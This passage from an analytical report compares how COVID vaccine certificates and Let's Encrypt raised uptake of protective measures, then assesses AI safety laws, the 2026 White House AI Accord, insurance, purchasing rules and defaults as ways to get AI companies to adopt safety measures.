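| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 |

By these estimates, certificates account for a little over half of the rise in each country. The German effect became significant only at the end of November, when the government extended certificates to workplaces, which may be why Mills and Rüttenauer missed it. Oliu-Barton and colleagues caution that their analysis can't directly establish cause. But two methods with different weaknesses both showed large effects in France and Italy, which makes coincidence less likely.

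*The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review, found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to higher uptake. Some of those studies only asked people what they would do. In one American survey, the prospect of a certificate made no difference to people who didn't want one.

Stricter rules did not always work better. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* found that certificates were associated with more vaccination in all eight countries it studied, but that compulsory vaccination had mixed results. The increase in Italy was delayed or temporary, and daily doses in Austria kept falling. The people still unvaccinated by then may have been the hardest to persuade.

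#### Did the extra vaccination reduce illness?

Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that certificates prevented about 4,000 deaths in France, 1,300 in Italy and 1,100 in Germany by the end of 2021, though the German range includes zero. They calculated these figures from the estimated increase in vaccination and the vaccines' known effectiveness. The figures are plausible, but any error in the estimated increase carries over into them.

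Case numbers are harder to interpret. According to the University of Oxford, cases in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland fell relative to the comparison countries, while cases in Israel and Denmark rose. This pattern doesn't follow vaccination closely, since Israel had the largest increase in doses and Germany had no significant increase. Many governments introduced certificates because cases were already rising, which also distorts the comparison.

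*The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* found that cases fell in every UK nation except England after certificates became compulsory, but it could not separate the effect of certificates from that of other measures introduced around the same time. The evidence that certificates raised uptake is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced infections.

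### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts web pages as they are sent, so that others on the network cannot read or alter them. To offer it, a website needs a certificate, a digital file in which a trusted organisation confirms who controls the site's address.

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) describes a non-profit service that has issued these certificates free and automatically since December 2015. Earlier that year, the five largest suppliers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single address. Administrators often took over an hour to install one and had to repeat the work every year or so. Many also made mistakes, and a 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured.

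Let's Encrypt removed what vaccine researchers call constraints. Site owners who were already willing to encrypt no longer had to pay or learn how.

When Let's Encrypt began its service, fewer than 40% of pages loaded in Firefox used HTTPS (Let's Encrypt, 2017). Aas and colleagues report that over the next four years the share in Chrome roughly doubled, to between 72% and 95%. There is no comparison group, so these figures can't show how much of the increase was due to Let's Encrypt.

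Let's Encrypt seems to explain only part of the growth in encrypted page loads. By 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other suppliers combined, but they protected only 3.6% of new encrypted connections in Firefox's test version. Most of its sites were small, so much of the growth probably came from large sites that bought certificates elsewhere.

Browsers also put pressure on site owners when they began marking unencrypted pages as insecure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone* reports that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 58% in 2017 to 81%, and that Let's Encrypt attributed the rise to ease of use combined with incentives. In Shlegeris's terms, the free service reduced the inconvenience of encryption, and browsers added to the pressure to adopt it. The figures can't show how much each contributed.

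#### What happens when protection is automatic?

Many site owners never had to decide whether to adopt encryption. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched it on for every customer. The largest network hosted nearly 34 million sites with these certificates, or 27% of the publicly accessible total. Automation also helped sites stay protected. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2% of those using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all encrypted sites.

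Even so, the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome levelled off at 95% to 99% from 2020, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*. In *HTTPS by default*, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users' permission before first opening any public site without encryption. That would put pressure on the last few sites that had not adopted encryption despite a free tool.

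A rival system called DANE was a good measure that failed to spread. Its designers published it three years before Let's Encrypt opened, but it worked only if browsers supported it. Browser makers had little reason to support it while no sites used it, and sites had little reason to adopt it while no browser could read it. This is a version of the problem in which two firms each wait for the other to take precautions. Let's Encrypt avoided it because its certificates worked in existing browsers from the first day.

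Marks on AI-generated images are more like DANE, because they help viewers only if platforms read them. A free marking tool could therefore spread widely among image generators and still achieve little.

#### Encryption and harm

Encryption protects a page on its way to the reader, but it doesn't guarantee that the site's owner is honest. Aas and colleagues note that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, now use HTTPS. They don't estimate how much spying or tampering the wider use of encryption has prevented.

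If a free AI filter became as common as HTTPS, its coverage alone would be weak evidence of how much harm it had prevented. This limitation matters less for encryption, because engineers understand well what encryption does when it is set up correctly.

### Laws on AI

Several laws now require AI companies to take safety measures, whether or not the companies think the measures are worthwhile. Fines make carelessness more expensive, and rules that also bind competitors reduce the fear of falling behind.

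| Law | Main duties | In force from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; for the most capable, assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks and provide human oversight in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
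| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The European fines could be far larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas a $1 million fine would be less than an hour of its revenue. The American laws may still have an effect, because a company found to have broken its own published framework could also lose customers and the trust of regulators.

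The European Commission can also demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers cover companies such as Meta that refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

The EU had planned to apply most of its high-risk rules in August 2026 but postponed them. These rules matter most for deployers, which the American laws on advanced models largely don't cover. Some state laws do cover deployers. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers about any use of AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

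#### Did the deadlines improve safety frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind, for instance, extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. This is the best available sign that AI laws have raised uptake, and it fits what happened with COVID certificates, when many people acted before the rule took effect.

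The timing doesn't prove that the laws were responsible. All five companies faced the laws at once, so there is no similar group without a deadline for comparison. Their models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave them another reason to write more. Mistral, the leading European developer, had no framework, although the EU's rules apply to it too.

The improvement was also partly on paper, because a framework can get longer without constraining the company. The institute says the new frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Four of the five companies also weakened their promises to pause during roughly the same period.

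Researchers could test the effect of these laws more carefully by comparing measures that a law requires with measures it doesn't. If only incident reporting was compulsory, and companies improved it but not their weight security, the law would be a more likely explanation. In California, researchers could also compare developers by size, because only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. If deployers in the EU stopped preparing once the EU postponed its deadline, the deadline was probably why they had been preparing.

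Even a successful test would show only that companies adopted more measures. To find out whether the laws reduced harm, researchers would need consistent incident records from before and after the laws. The new reporting duties may eventually supply the later records.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety agreement. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation in the United States.

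National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the Accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an external auditor should check it independently, and a committee of the company's board should make sure that managers fix any problems. The Accord carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify what the auditor must test.

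According to Ruberry (2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), the White House then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) reported that it had adopted its charter by mid-October.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA lists them:

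- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 White House commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism. Outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies' minimum standards are not due until a month after they hire the auditors, so the auditors may start work without an agreed standard to audit against.

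By early December the Accord had produced a charter and a timetable, but none of the timetable's dates had arrived, so outsiders had no completed step to assess. In November OpenAI had announced that four organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. If it counts them as its external auditor, it will have met the deadline with an arrangement that its own security incidents may have prompted regardless of the Accord.

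Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments state what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months later. Under the Accord, the auditors' findings go to the company's own board. Unless companies also publish these findings, the public may learn that every signatory hired an auditor but not what the auditors found.

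### Insurance, purchasing and default settings

Other proposals for raising uptake rest mainly on argument, at least as far as AI is concerned.

Insurers could charge careful companies less. Suppose an insurer charges $2 million a year to cover a company's AI systems, but $1.5 million if the company isolates its test environments properly. A company that could do this for $300,000 would save $200,000. But to set the discount, the insurer must know how much isolation reduces losses, and AI incident records are too patchy to show this. Insurance also gives companies no reason to prevent harm for which nobody can hold them liable.

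Purchasing rules are the closest equivalent to a COVID certificate. A government or hospital could refuse to buy an AI system that hasn't been tested, so a supplier that skipped the test would lose the sale. In Staufer and colleagues' study of AI agents, documented compliance with the standards that customers ask for was much more common than documented sandboxing, which hints that customers' demands work. But nobody has tested whether the demands caused the difference. A purchasing rule also works only if the buyer can check the supplier's claim, and a hospital can't easily see whether a supplier's filter is running, whereas a restaurant could scan a COVID certificate at the door.

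The evidence for default settings is stronger and comes from hosting companies that automatically encrypted their customers' sites. AI platforms could likewise make optional guardrails the default, as HubSpot largely does with human approval.

Defaults appear to be weaker when the deployer controls the software, since many products built on open image models lack watermarks. A company that builds its own product can lose a safeguard by leaving out one piece of code, whereas a site owner whose host encrypts everything has no reason to turn encryption off.

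### Objections to compulsory measures

A law can oblige companies to keep using a weak measure after better ones appear. This might have happened with website certificates. Some suppliers sold more expensive certificates for which their staff checked the owner's identity documents by hand. Aas and colleagues cite research finding that visitors didn't notice or understand the difference, and browsers have been removing the special symbols that marked these sites. A law requiring these certificates would have ruled out a fully automatic service like Let's Encrypt, and many small sites might then have stayed unencrypted.

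A law could require proof that a company's controls work instead of specifying which controls to use. National Law Review makes a similar case for independent audits, noting that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. This is a good approach where auditors have reliable tests, but for many AI risks they don't, and a vague duty to be safe could let a company choose an undemanding auditor. Alternatively, a law could name specific measures and require regulators to review the list every year or two.

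Critics also argue that compulsory measures favour large companies. A $500,000 audit costs a company earning $5 billion 0.01% of its revenue, but it costs a start-up earning $2 million 25%. California's revenue threshold protects small developers from much of this burden. But a small developer can still release a capable model, and people blocked by other companies' safeguards may switch to it.

Governments could avoid that gap by paying for shared tools instead of exempting small companies. The non-profit behind Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018, and by the following January it had issued certificates for 223 million web addresses. Most AI safety measures would be harder to automate, because a test written for one product may not suit another. But a standard set of attacks for testing chatbots, or a free filter that a regulator had checked, could cut costs enough for a start-up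 to follow the same rule as its larger competitors.
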